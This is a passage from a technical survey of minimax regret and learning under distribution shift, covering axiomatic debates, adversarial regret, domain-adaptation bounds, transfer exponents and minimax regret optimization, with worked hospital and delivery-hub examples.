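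An average whose weights are real probabilities satisfies all three conditions in the table, because listing a distribution twice would only split its weight between the two copies. Savage himself held that choosing in a fully consistent way amounts to having probabilities. But people turn to worst cases because they don't trust any particular set of probabilities, so they have to give up one of the conditions. Bonus invariance seems harder to give up when the distributions differ greatly in difficulty, while independence of irrelevant alternatives seems harder to give up when the policy class is arbitrary or still growing.

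Later work weakens the axiomatic case for Wald's rule where unavoidable loss matters most. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that Milnor's axioms single out that rule only if the ranges of achievable results overlap between states. Suppose one hospital's patients are so hard to diagnose that every policy does worse there than any policy does elsewhere. Wald's rule then ranks policies only by their results at that hospital, but a rule that ignores the hospital altogether also satisfies the axioms. Puppe and Schlag find a similar dependence on overlap for minimax regret.

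Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, brings together several axiomatic versions of minimax regret and treats the reversals Chernoff objected to as information about the decision-maker. Someone who minimizes regret under a single known distribution also minimizes expected loss, so an unchosen option cannot affect the choice. Stoye uses failures of independence to identify *ambiguity*, uncertainty that the person does not reduce to one set of probabilities. This explains when the reversals occur but does not make them more acceptable to someone who shares Chernoff's view.

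### Adversarial regret

In a 2026 dispute over what to subtract, Kurtz and van Parys object that ordinary regret compares a decision with the best one for each distribution, including the most favorable distribution. A decision that minimizes worst-case regret may therefore do worse in bad cases, and even in the predicted case, in order to do better in good ones. They are concerned with machine-learning forecasts, which are often accurate but have no useful bound on their error, so nobody knows how large the family of distributions should be.

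Let $\mathcal P_\gamma$ contain every distribution within a distance $\gamma$ of the forecast, and let $V_\gamma(f)$ be the highest risk of $f$ over $\mathcal P_\gamma$. Kurtz and van Parys define *adversarial regret* as

$$A_\gamma(f)=V_\gamma(f)-\min_{g\in F}V_\gamma(g).$$

The subtracted term is the *oracle robust cost*, the lowest worst-case risk available to someone who knows how wrong the forecast could be but not what the true distribution is. This is a weaker comparator than the one in ordinary regret, which knows the distribution itself. *Globalized adversarial regret optimization* (GARO) then looks for the policy with the smallest $\alpha$ such that

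$$A_\gamma(f)\le \alpha\,\phi(\gamma)\quad\text{for every }\gamma.$$

The user chooses the function $\phi$. Setting $\phi$ to 1 limits the absolute gap to the oracle, and setting it to the oracle robust cost limits the percentage gap. DRO minimizes adversarial regret at one chosen $\gamma$ and gives no guarantee for larger errors, while GARO limits adversarial regret at every $\gamma$.

Kurtz and van Parys illustrate this with the delivery hub from the previous section. The MRO hub did worse than the hub at the forecast mean even at $\gamma=0$, when the forecast is exactly right. The GARO hub stayed within about 0.046 of the oracle robust cost at every $\gamma$. GARO does not guarantee a small gap in general. When $\alpha$ is large, no single decision stays close to the oracle for every size of error.

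Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that whether minimizing regret makes a decision bolder or more cautious should depend on the payoffs. Their newspaper seller, for example, orders more boldly because the costs are asymmetric. But this reply does not fully account for the hub example, where squared distance penalizes errors equally in all directions. The MRO hub moves because customers can appear only at certain locations, so the possible mean locations are not spread evenly around the forecast mean. If customers could be anywhere, the two hubs would coincide.

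The two papers agree on much of the mathematics. For strictly convex quadratic losses and Wasserstein distances of type 2 or higher, Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that ERM minimizes worst-case regret however large the family is. For other smooth losses with a unique ERM solution, the regret-minimizing policy differs from ERM by an amount that shrinks faster than the radius of the family, while the DRO policy's difference from ERM is typically proportional to the radius. They conclude that ERM is often good enough. Kurtz and van Parys also find that ERM minimizes worst-case regret in the hub problem, but they object that the regret-minimizing hub offers no extra protection. A company that one bad year would bankrupt has reason to side with Kurtz and van Parys, because an unavoidable loss could bankrupt it just as an avoidable one could.

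However, Kurtz and van Parys show that if customers can be anywhere, even a small forecast error makes the worst-case cost infinite for every hub. The worst-case regret of the forecast hub is at most $\gamma^2$, so regret can still distinguish a good location from a bad one.

Nor does adversarial regret escape Chernoff's objection, since it also subtracts the best result in the class. Suppose the only possible values of $\gamma$ are zero and one larger value, and $\phi=1$:

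| Policy | Risk if the forecast is right | Worst-case risk at the larger $\gamma$ | Highest adversarial regret without F | Highest adversarial regret with F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 19 | 5 | 7 |
| E | 6 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| F | 7 | 12 | – | 7 |

GARO chooses D when F is unavailable. Once F is available, it chooses E.

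## Bounds for one training and one target distribution

A hospital that has not recorded which of its patients had sepsis cannot calculate a model's loss, drop or regret on those patients. Learning theory instead provides upper bounds, which combine the model's results on the training distribution with a measure of how much the target distribution differs from it.

The simplest measure is the largest change in risk of any policy in the class:

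$$D=\sup_{g\in F}\big|R_P(g)-R_{P_0}(g)\big|.$$

By definition, no policy's performance drop exceeds $D$. Regret takes one more step. The risk of $f$ rises by at most $D$. The best achievable risk falls by at most $D$, because every policy $g$ has $R_P(g)\ge R_{P_0}(g)-D\ge R^*_{P_0}-D$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Regret}_P(f)\le \big(R_{P_0}(f)+D\big)-\big(R^*_{P_0}-D\big)=\mathrm{Regret}_{P_0}(f)+2D.$$

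We call $\mathrm{Regret}_{P_0}(f)$ the *training regret*. The factor of 2 is necessary in general because, if two policies have the same training risk, the risk of one can rise by $D$ while the other's falls by $D$.

Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri (2023), in *Best-Effort Adaptation*, call $D$ the *labeled discrepancy*, because calculating it takes labels from both distributions. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, uses the same doubling with a coarser quantity in place of $D$, the total variation distance between the distributions plus the average difference between their labeling rules. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2024), in *Help Me Help You*, keep the change in difficulty explicit, which gives a tighter bound:

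$$\mathrm{Regret}_P(f)\le \mathrm{Regret}_{P_0}(f)+D-\big(R^*_P-R^*_{P_0}\big).$$

For a given $D$, the largest possible regret is smaller when the target is harder. If $R^*_P$ is unknown, the bound is again the worst case, $2D$.

### Differences between pairs of policies

Regret depends only on how policies compare with each other, so a bound on regret does not need every risk to stay the same. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the largest and smallest performance drop in the class. For any two policies,

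$$R_P(f)-R_P(g)=\big[R_{P_0}(f)-R_{P_0}(g)\big]+\big[\mathrm{Drop}(f)-\mathrm{Drop}(g)\big]\le \mathrm{Regret}_{P_0}(f)+\Delta.$$

Taking $g$ to be the best policy for $P$ gives $\mathrm{Regret}_P(f)\le\mathrm{Regret}_{P_0}(f)+\Delta$. Every drop lies between $-D$ and $D$, so $\Delta\le 2D$, and this bound is never worse than the first.

For squared error, a pure noise shift adds the same amount to every policy's risk, so $\Delta=0$ and regret does not change. If the noise variance rises from 1 to 4, every policy's drop is 3, and the bound with $2D$ allows regret to rise by up to 6.

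The invented hospital shows how loose both bounds can be. Its class has four policies, since each of the two patient profiles can be flagged or not. The policy that ERM selects has zero training regret, so the last two columns are bounds on its target regret:

| Shift | Drop | Regret | $D$ | Bound $2D$ | Bound $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift | 0.21 | 0 | 2.24 | 4.48 | 2.80 |
| Relation shift | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
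| Noise shift | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

After the noise shift, $\Delta$ is 0.05 because the advantage of leaving profile B patients unflagged, averaged over all patients, shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05.

After the input shift, the bound of 4.48 is *vacuous* because it exceeds 4, the largest possible loss. The bound is this large because of the policy that flags no one, whose risk falls from 2.96 to 0.72. No sensible learner would choose that policy after seeing the training data. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) discusses a remedy called *localization*, which considers only policies with low training regret. If the hospital can rule out every policy with a training regret above 0.10, the largest change in regret among the rest is 0.35.

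### Bounds that need fewer labels

Hospitals often have the new patients' measurements but not their outcomes. Let $L_P(f,g)$ be the average loss of $f$ on inputs from $P$ if $g$'s predictions were the true outcomes. When every error has a loss of 1, this is the share of cases on which $f$ and $g$ disagree. The *discrepancy distance* is the largest change in this quantity for any pair of policies:

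$$\mathrm{disc}(P_0,P)=\sup_{f,g\in F}\big|L_{P_0}(f,g)-L_P(f,g)\big|.$$

Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, use the example of predicting heart disease in Budapest and in Long Beach, California, from age and cholesterol. A policy that flags everyone over 60 and one that flags everyone over 70 disagree only about patients aged between 60 and 70. If such patients made up 5% of cases in Budapest and 40% in Long Beach, the discrepancy would be at least 0.35. Calculating this doesn't require knowing who had heart disease.

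Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the best-known bound of this kind. For a policy $f$ and a loss that counts errors,

$$R_P(f)\le R_{P_0}(f)+\mathrm{disc}(P_0,P)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{g\in F}\big[R_{P_0}(g)+R_P(g)\big].$$

The first term is the error of $f$ on the training distribution. The second is the divergence between the two sets of inputs, which many papers define as twice $\mathrm{disc}$ and then halve in the bound. The third, $\lambda$, is the joint error of the best shared policy, the one whose errors on the two distributions have the lowest sum. To prove the bound, let $g$ be that policy. Whenever $f$ is wrong, either $g$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so

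$$R_P(f)\le L_P(f,g)+R_P(g)\le L_{P_0}(f,g)+\mathrm{disc}+R_P(g)\le R_{P_0}(f)+R_{P_0}(g)+\mathrm{disc}+R_P(g).$$

This bounds the absolute target error. Subtracting $R_{P_0}(f)$ bounds the drop by $\mathrm{disc}+\lambda$. The same argument works with the distributions swapped, so $D\le\mathrm{disc}+\lambda$. The elementary comparison then bounds target regret by the training regret plus $2\,\mathrm{disc}+2\lambda$. Kouw and Loog state the result in this form for a classifier trained on a finite sample, with an extra term for sampling error.

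The bound has a serious weakness when used to bound regret. If the two distributions are identical and the best policy is wrong 10% of the time, $\mathrm{disc}$ is zero but $\lambda$ is 0.20, so the bound on that policy's target error is 30%. Subtracting the best target error of 10% gives a regret bound of 20 percentage points, although the policy's target regret is zero.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, avoid this. Let $f^*_0$ and $f^*_P$ be the best policies in the class for the training and target distributions. Their Theorem 8 covers any loss that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality (going from one prediction to another through a third never reduces the loss):

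$$R_P(f)\le R^*_P+L_{P_0}(f,f^*_0)+\mathrm{disc}(P_0,P)+L_{P_0}(f^*_0,f^*_P).$$

The proof compares $f$ with $f^*_P$ rather than with a shared policy. The triangle inequality gives $R_P(f)\le L_P(f,f^*_P)+R^*_P$. Replacing $P$ with $P_0$ in the first term adds at most $\mathrm{disc}$ to the bound. A second use of the triangle inequality then bounds $L_{P_0}(f,f^*_P)$ by $L_{P_0}(f,f^*_0)+L_{P_0}(f^*_0,f^*_P)$.

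As written, Theorem 8 also bounds absolute target error. But $R^*_P$ appears on the right with a coefficient of exactly 1, so moving it across leaves a regret bound:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_P(f)\le L_{P_0}(f,f^*_0)+\mathrm{disc}(P_0,P)+L_{P_0}(f^*_0,f^*_P).$$

The three terms are the disagreement between $f$ and the best training policy, the discrepancy, and the disagreement between the best training policy and the best target policy. All three are zero in the example with identical distributions, however large the unavoidable error is.

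Mansour and colleagues compare the two bounds in the extreme case where the class has only one policy and both distributions have the same labeling rule. Theorem 8 gives the policy's actual target error, while the bound from Ben-David and colleagues adds twice the policy's training error to that. If the training error is at least as high as the target error (the paper prints this condition the wrong way round), the Ben-David bound is at least three times the actual error. Mansour and colleagues add that a factor of 3 can also occur in more realistic cases, especially when the class fits the true labels badly, as in the example above, with 30% against 10%.

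Neither bound is tighter in every case. The bound in Theorem 8 is at least as tight as the older one when the two best policies are the same. The older bound can be smaller when the two best policies disagree on many inputs but a single policy does well on both distributions. If some policy in the class makes no errors on either distribution, then $\lambda$ is zero, and the drop and regret of any policy without training errors are at most $\mathrm{disc}$.

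Theorem 8 also has weaknesses. Disagreement with the best training policy can be much larger than training regret. For example, two classifiers that are each wrong on 10% of patients, but on different patients, disagree on 20%. The theorem also does not apply to squared error, which violates the triangle inequality, or to the sepsis loss, which is not symmetric.

A more basic problem is that $\lambda$ and $f^*_P$ both depend on target labels. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) marks both bounds as containing a term that cannot be estimated. A small discrepancy alone does not guarantee a small rise in regret. In the invented hospital, the discrepancy is zero for the relation shift, but regret rises by 0.40.

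### Input shift with a bounded density ratio

For input shifts, there is a bound that multiplies the training regret instead of adding to it. Let $p_0$ and $p$ be the densities of the inputs in training and on the target, and suppose that $p(x)\le B\,p_0(x)$ for every $x$. Suppose also that $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same and that the class contains a policy $f^*$ that makes the best decision at every input. The shortfall of $f$ at $x$ is

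$$e_f(x)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(z,f)\mid x]-\mathbb{E}[\ell(z,f^*)\mid x]\ \ge 0.$$

It is the same under both distributions, and $f^*$ is the best policy for both. Regret is therefore the average shortfall, and

$$\mathrm{Regret}_P(f)=\int p(x)\,e_f(x)\,dx\ \le\ B\int p_0(x)\,e_f(x)\,dx=B\cdot\mathrm{Regret}_{P_0}(f).$$

The step from $p$ to $B\,p_0$ works only because $e_f(x)$ is never negative. Chen and Feng (2026) write the regret of a classifier this way in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*. If 90% of patients with certain measurements have a disease, predicting that they are healthy raises the error rate from 0.1 to 0.9, a shortfall of 0.8.

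In the invented hospital, the input shift raises the share of profile B patients from 20% to 90%, so the density ratio is at most 4.5. Flagging everyone has a training regret of 0.10 and a target regret of 0.45, exactly 4.5 times as much.

The drop cannot be bounded by a multiple of training regret. The ERM policy has zero training regret, yet its drop is 0.21, all of it due to a change in difficulty. For nonnegative losses, $R_P(f)\le B\,R_{P_0}(f)$, so the drop is at most $(B-1)R_{P_0}(f)$, here 0.56. This bound depends on the training risk rather than the training regret, so more training data cannot reduce it below $(B-1)R^*_{P_0}$.

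The bound also depends on the other two assumptions. In the misspecified class that can only flag everyone or no one, flagging everyone has zero training regret but a target regret of 0.10 after the same input shift. A relation shift breaks the bound in any class.

The ratio is often too large for the bound to be useful. It is infinite if some target inputs never occur in training, or if both distributions are normal and the target has the larger variance. It also grows quickly with the number of measurements in each input. With 20 independent measurements, each with a maximum ratio of 2, the maximum joint ratio is $2^{20}$, or about a million.

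But when the ratio is modest, this bound can be far better than one based on discrepancy. In an example from Hanneke and Kpotufe's 2020 paper, each policy is a threshold, training inputs are uniform between 0 and 2, target inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the true label changes at 0.5. The density ratio is 2, so a threshold with a training error of 0.001 has a target error of at most 0.002. $D$ is 0.25, so any bound that adds $D$ stays above 0.25 no matter how much training data there is.

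Awasthi and colleagues prove that the discrepancy term is tight in a bound on absolute loss that must hold for every policy in the class. This is consistent with the example because the policies that attain $D$ are thresholds at 0 and 1. These are wrong on a quarter of the training inputs, so a learner with reasonable data would reject them.

### Transfer exponents

Hanneke and Kpotufe generalize the density-ratio bound by comparing regrets directly. A number $\rho>0$ is a *transfer exponent* if there is a constant $C$ such that, for every policy in the class,

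$$\mathrm{Regret}_P(f)^{\rho}\le C\cdot\mathrm{Regret}_{P_0}(f).$$

The density-ratio bound is the case $\rho=1$ and $C=B$. A larger exponent requires much lower training regret to guarantee a given target regret. With $\rho=2$ and $C=1$, for example, a training regret of 0.0001 guarantees only that target regret is at most 0.01.

This happens when training inputs are rare near the decision boundary. Suppose the true threshold is 0 and target inputs are uniform around it, but the density of training inputs above the threshold falls linearly to zero as they approach it. Placing the threshold a small distance $t$ above 0 causes target errors in proportion to $t$ but training errors in proportion to $t^2$, so $\rho=2$. If the two distributions are swapped, the exponent is 1, so transfer is easier from the target distribution to the training distribution than the reverse. A symmetric distance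 such as the discrepancy cannot reflect this difference because it has the same value in both directions. If training inputs are concentrated near the boundary, $\rho$ can be below 1, and training data are then more useful than the same number of target cases.

Unlike density ratios, transfer exponents also depend on the policy class. Suppose the training inputs lie on a sphere around the origin, the target inputs lie on a larger one, and every policy has a flat decision boundary through the origin. No target input occurs in training, so the density ratio is infinite. But each boundary divides both spheres in the same proportions, so $\rho=1$ and $C=1$.

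The exponent determines how fast regret can fall. Let $n_0$ and $n$ be the numbers of labeled training and target cases, and let $v$ be the class's *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that it can label in every possible way. Without assumptions about noise, and apart from constants and logarithms, the lowest target regret that a learner can guarantee is

$$\min\left\{\left(\frac{v}{n_0}\right)^{1/(2\rho)},\ \left(\frac{v}{n}\right)^{1/2}\right\}.$$

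With $\rho=2$ and $v=10$, 100,000 training cases are about as useful as 1,000 target cases. The formula is a minimum, so a learner who knew which sample was more useful could achieve this rate with that sample alone. Hanneke and Kpotufe give a method that achieves it without that knowledge. It minimizes error on the training sample among policies whose target-sample error is close to the lowest.

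If the best training policy is not the best target policy, no finite exponent works. In that case, Hanneke and Kpotufe measure target risk relative to the best training policy and add that policy's target regret to the bound. After the relation shift in the invented hospital, that target regret is 0.40.

### Recent results

Hanneke and Kpotufe's later paper, revised in October 2026, replaces the exponent with a function, the *weak modulus of transfer*. It gives the highest target regret of any policy whose training regret is at most $\varepsilon$:

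$$\delta(\varepsilon)=\sup\{\mathrm{Regret}_P(f): f\in F,\ \mathrm{Regret}_{P_0}(f)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

Discrepancies, density ratios and transfer exponents all give upper bounds on $\delta$. The best possible guarantee in terms of $\delta$ is again the one obtained by ignoring one of the two samples.

Using both samples can give lower regret than using either alone. Suppose one image classifier recognizes objects and another recognizes the backgrounds that usually accompany them. Both do equally well in training, but on the target the first has zero regret and the second has regret 0.25. Training data alone cannot distinguish them, so $\delta(\varepsilon)$ is at least 0.25 for every $\varepsilon$. A small target sample that rules out policies with regret above 0.20 eliminates the second classifier, and the training data can then help select a policy with regret well below 0.20. Hanneke and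 Kpotufe capture this with a *strong modulus*, the highest target regret among policies that do well on both distributions. They prove that it offers no improvement when the loss and the class are both convex, as in linear regression.

Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, nevertheless finds gains from combining samples in regression with squared error. The moduli use only a policy's total regret, while Zamolodtchikov's method adapts to the number of observations near each input. It also handles unbounded inputs, for which transfer exponents can be infinite. The key quantity is the *transfer function*, the average of $p_0(x)^{-\gamma}$ over target inputs. This average is large or infinite when many target inputs lie where training inputs are rare.

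For example, suppose the chance that an input exceeds $x$ falls as $1/x$ on the target but only as $x^{-1/4}$ in training, and that the unknown function has a bounded slope. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Zamolodtchikov's formulas give a regret of 0.01 with either 1,000 training cases or 10,000 target cases alone, and 0.006 with both. The target cases are more informative about common inputs, and the training cases about extreme ones.

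Chen and Feng study learners that train on a mixture in which target data have total weight $\alpha$. For binary classification with the hinge loss, a convex substitute for counting errors, they calculate exactly how large the target regret can be for a given regret on the mixture. Where both distributions favor the same label, the target regret is at most $1/\alpha$ times the mixture regret. This matches the density-ratio bound, because no input can be more than $1/\alpha$ times as common in the target as in the mixture.

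When the two distributions favor different labels, the result depends on their weights in the mixture. Suppose that at some input the target data favor one label by 0.2 and the other data favor the opposite label by 0.3. If the other data have more than 40% of the weight, the mixture favors the wrong label for the target, so a policy can have zero regret on the mixture and still choose that label. If they have just under 40%, choosing the wrong label at that input gives a regret near zero on the mixture but 0.2 on the target, so no fixed multiple of the mixture regret bounds the target regret for all weights below 40%.

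They also show that unlimited training data have limited value when the relation between the distributions is uncertain. In one class of problems, the training data carry a signal of strength $s$ about the target boundary, but their own boundary may be tilted by up to $\tau$. The lowest achievable regret is then proportional to

$$\left[n+\frac{s^2}{1/n_0+\tau^2}\right]^{-1}.$$

The training cases are equivalent to at most $s^2/\tau^2$ target cases, up to a constant factor, however large $n_0$ becomes. If the tilt is a tenth of the signal strength, this ratio is 100.

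*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) assumes a bounded density ratio for whole tasks instead of single inputs. It studies transformers that learn a new regression task from examples in their input. If each kind of task is at most a fixed factor more common in testing than in pretraining, the pretrained transformer's regret falls at the best possible rate as the number of examples grows, even compared with methods that know the test distribution of tasks.

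The main bounds differ in what they limit and in how they fail:

| Bound | Quantity bounded | Assumptions | What makes it vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change in risk, $D$ | Drop (by $D$) and regret (by training regret plus $2D$) | Finite risks | Any policy in the class, however poor, whose risk changes greatly |
| Spread of drops, $\Delta$ | Regret | Finite risks | Policies whose risks change by very different amounts |
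| Ben-David and colleagues | Absolute target error, and hence the drop | Every error has the same loss | No policy does well on both distributions, or the discrepancy is large |
| Mansour and colleagues, Theorem 8 | Regret, once $R^*_P$ is moved across | Symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality | The two best policies often disagree, or the discrepancy is large |
| Density ratio | Regret | Input shift only; ratio at most $B$; class contains the best decision at every input | Target inputs that are absent or very rare in training |
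| Transfer exponent | Regret | One exponent and constant hold for the whole class | A very large exponent, or a best training policy that is not best on the target |
| Chen and Feng | Target regret, from regret on a mixture | Binary classification with hinge loss; some weight on target data | The other data cancel or outvote the target data on most target inputs |

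## Bounds that hold for every distribution in a family

The bounds in the previous section cover one target distribution. A company that sells a sepsis model to many hospitals needs a guarantee for all of them, even though it ships a single policy $\hat f$. For regret, such a guarantee has the form

$$\mathrm{Regret}_P(\hat f)\ \le\ \underbrace{\min_{g\in F}W(g)}_{\text{floor}}\ +\ \text{sampling term}\qquad\text{for every }P\in\mathcal P,$$

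where $W(g)$ is again the worst-case regret of $g$ over the family. The floor is the worst-case regret that MRO would achieve if the learner knew every distribution exactly. It depends on the family and the policy class, so more data can shrink only the sampling term. If the family contains the invented hospital before and after its relation shift, the floor is 0.10, or 0.08 if policies may randomize.

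### A bound from training data alone

Agarwal and Zhang prove a bound of this kind for a learner who has $n$ cases from the training distribution $P_0$ and none from the targets. The learner must know the weight $w_P(z)$ of each case $z$ under each target $P$, which is the case's probability under $P$ divided by its probability under $P_0$. Because a case includes the outcome, the weights can describe relation shifts as well as input shifts. After the relation shift at the invented hospital, a profile B patient with sepsis has a weight of 6 (60% against 10%), one without sepsis has a weight of 0.44 (40% against 90%), and profile A patients have a weight of 1.

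Weighting the training cases gives an estimate of the risk under any $P$ in the family:

$$\hat R_P(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_P(z_i)\,\ell(z_i,f).$$

The learner computes each policy's regret from these estimates and chooses the policy $\hat f_{\mathrm{MRO}}$ whose highest estimated regret is lowest. Theorem 2 then states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $P$ in the family satisfies

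$$\mathrm{Regret}_P(\hat f_{\mathrm{MRO}})\ \le\ \min_{g\in F}W(g)+\max_{P'\in\mathcal P}\,O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{P'}^2\,d}{n}}+\frac{B_{P'}\,d}{n}\right).$$

Here $B_P$ is the largest weight for $P$, and $\sigma_P^2$ is the average squared weight over the training distribution. The number $d$ grows with the richness of the policy class and with the logarithm of the number of distributions, so going from ten distributions to a thousand adds only about 4.6 to $d$. The $O$ hides a constant. The theorem assumes a finite family, losses between 0 and 1, and a loss that changes gradually with the prediction.

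A training sample of $n$ cases is roughly equivalent to $n/\sigma_P^2$ cases from $P$. After the input shift at the invented hospital, the weights are 4.5 for profile B and 0.125 for profile A, and $\sigma_P^2$ is about 4.1. A training sample of 6,637 patients, as at Chi-Mei, would then be equivalent to about 1,600 patients from the target.

Suppose every estimated risk is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. Each estimated regret is then within $2\varepsilon$ of the true regret, because the policy's own risk and the best achievable risk can each be off by $\varepsilon$. The chosen policy's true worst-case regret is therefore at most $2\varepsilon$ above its estimate. That estimate is no higher than the estimate for the truly best policy, which is at most $2\varepsilon$ above that policy's true worst-case regret. The chosen policy's true worst-case regret is therefore at most $4\varepsilon$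 above that of the best policy.

A family can also have a distribution for each decision rule instead of each place. Agarwal and Zhang give the example of learning to make one-off decisions from old records, such as which of several offers to show a customer. The records contain results only for the offers made at the time. Each new rule would choose different offers and so defines its own distribution. A model of the results that has low regret on all of these distributions is useful for comparing the rules, whichever one turns out to be best.

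### What the two methods promise

DRO has a similar guarantee, but for absolute loss. With the same sampling term, every $P$ in the family satisfies

$$R_P(\hat f_{\mathrm{DRO}})\ \le\ \min_{g\in F}V(g)+\text{sampling term},$$

where $V(g)$ is the worst-case risk of $g$. The right-hand side is the same for an easy distribution as for a hard one.

Corollary 3 puts the MRO bound in a comparable form. Suppose the class contains a policy $g$ whose regret is at most $\eta$ on every distribution. The floor is then at most $\eta$, and

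$$R_P(\hat f_{\mathrm{MRO}})\ \le\ R_P(g)+\eta+\text{sampling term}.$$

This compares the learned policy with $g$ on the same $P$. Under the same assumption, the DRO bound compares the learned policy with $g$ on whichever distribution is worst for $g$.

Agarwal and Zhang illustrate the difference with normal distributions that have the same mean but different variances (their theorem does not strictly apply, because squared error on normal data has no upper limit). The policy is a single guess at the outcome. Suppose the variances are 0.01 and 0.25, and the learner has 100 cases from each distribution:

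| | Low-noise target | High-noise target |
|---|---|---|
| Best achievable risk | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| MRO bound, without the sampling term | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| DRO bound, without the sampling term | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expected risk of the MRO guess | 0.0107 | 0.2507 |
| Expected risk of the DRO guess | 0.0125 | 0.2525 |

On the low-noise target, the DRO bound is 25 times the best achievable risk. The DRO guess has a risk far below this bound because both methods estimate the common mean, but it is still slightly worse than the MRO guess on both targets. DRO uses only the sample mean of the noisier distribution, because that distribution always has the higher loss, while MRO uses the midpoint of the two sample means.

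The DRO bound is sometimes tighter. In the earlier guessing example, where the means differ, the bound was 0.26 and the DRO guess had a risk of 0.25 on the noiseless distribution, although a risk of 0.04 was achievable there.

### Why regret is easier to estimate than loss

Noise in the outcomes affects the loss of every policy, but much of this effect cancels when two policies are compared on the same cases. Suppose outcomes have normal noise with a variance of 1, and a policy's predictions are all 0.1 too high. Its squared error has a standard deviation of 1.43 from case to case, while the difference between its squared error and that of the best policy has a standard deviation of only 0.2. Estimating the mean difference therefore takes about 1/50 as many cases as estimating the policy's own mean squared error to the same precision. If the predictions are only 0.01 too high, it takes about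 1/5,000 as many.

For squared error in general, let $f_P$ be the best policy for $P$. The difference in loss on one case is

$$(f(x)-y)^2-(f_P(x)-y)^2=\big(f(x)-f_P(x)\big)\big(f(x)+f_P(x)-2y\big).$$

If predictions and outcomes lie between −1 and 1, the last factor is at most 4 in absolute value, so the variance of the difference is at most 16 times the average squared distance between $f$ and $f_P$. Agarwal and Zhang show that this average squared distance is at most the regret of $f$ if the class is *convex*, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its policies. The noise in a policy's estimated regret therefore disappears as the policy approaches the best one.

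The convexity of the class matters here. If the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the class contains only the guesses 0 and 1, both guesses have zero regret. Yet their losses differ by 1 on every case, so the estimated difference in their average losses stays noisy.

With squared error and a convex class, Theorem 4 improves the bound. Writing $r^*$ for the floor and $B$ for the largest weight in the family,

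$$\mathrm{Regret}_P(\hat f_{\mathrm{MRO}})\ \le\ r^*+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{r^*Bd}{n}}+\frac{Bd}{n}\right).$$

If one policy is best for every distribution, $r^*=0$ and regret falls in proportion to $B/n$. Ignoring constants, with $B=4.5$, $d=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, $Bd/n$ is 0.0045, while the slower rate in Theorem 2 gives about 0.07. If $r^*>0$, the square-root term dominates in large samples, and the excess over $r^*$ shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Agarwal and Zhang also write the bound as $O(r^*+Bd/n)$, which keeps the fast rate but allows the regret to be a constant multiple of $r^*$.

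By contrast, Proposition 6 states that DRO's worst-case risk can exceed the minimum by an amount of order $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$, even under the same assumptions. The example has two distributions with means one unit apart, and each outcome is 1 above or 1 below its distribution's mean. The printed proof shows only that the excess is *at most* of this order. A direct calculation gives a typical excess of about $0.8/\sqrt n$, so the slow rate is correct apart from the logarithm.

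The example does not show an advantage for MRO, though. The floor is 0.25, and MRO chooses almost the same guess as DRO, so MRO's worst-case regret also exceeds the floor by about $0.8/\sqrt n$. A fair comparison of the rates needs a floor of zero.

MRO and DRO can give different results if two hospitals have no inputs in common, so that the policy makes a separate guess for each. Suppose both have normal noise with a variance of 1, and the learner has 5,000 cases from each. Under MRO, the policy guesses each hospital's sample mean and has a regret of about 0.0002. DRO depends on the average losses, which differ between the hospitals by about 0.02 through chance alone. At the hospital with the lower loss in the sample, all guesses that keep its average loss below the other hospital's satisfy DRO equally well, including some with a regret of about 0.02. The regret that DRO allows shrinks only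 as $1/\sqrt n$. Choosing the most accurate of these guesses would avoid the problem, but the DRO criterion does not require it.

### Scaling the regret for distant targets

The sampling term above depends on the largest weight in the whole family. Adding one target that looks very different from the training data therefore weakens the guarantee for every other distribution. Agarwal and Zhang address this with *scaled MRO*, which divides the regret on each distribution by a measure of how hard that regret is to estimate. For squared error and a convex class, they divide by the largest weight, $B_P$. The bound becomes

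$$\mathrm{Regret}_P(\hat f)\ \le\ B_P\left[r_s+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{r_s\,d}{n}}+\frac dn\right)\right],\qquad r_s=\min_{g\in F}\max_{P'\in\mathcal P}\frac{\mathrm{Regret}_{P'}(g)}{B_{P'}}.$$

If one policy is best for every distribution, $r_s=0$ and each target's sampling term depends only on its own weights. Suppose the family contains the training distribution, with a largest weight of 1, and a distant target with a largest weight of 100. With $d=10$ and $n=100{,}000$, the unscaled bound is of order 0.01 for both. The scaled bound is of order 0.01 for the distant target and 0.0001 for the training distribution. In linear regression, when the true relation is linear, the guarantee on the training distribution is almost as good as that of ordinary least squares, weaker only by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the number of distributions.

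When no policy suits every distribution, scaling can greatly increase regret on a distant target. Suppose the best guess is 0 for the training distribution and 1 for the target. MRO gives a guess of 0.5, with a regret of 0.25 on each. Scaled MRO gives a guess of about 0.09, with a regret of 0.008 on the training distribution and 0.83 on the target. This is reasonable if the target is an unlikely scenario that the training data hardly cover, but if it is a real hospital, scaling makes the policy worse for its patients because they were rare in the training data.

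### When the floor is high

A uniform regret bound says little if the best policies for different distributions are far apart. Mo and colleagues describe the floor geometrically for linear regression. Each group of data has its own best coefficients, which form a point in space. If the inputs have the same variances and correlations in every group, the MRO coefficients are the center of the smallest ellipsoid of a fixed shape that contains all these points, and the floor is the square of its radius. (With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the ellipsoid is a ball.)

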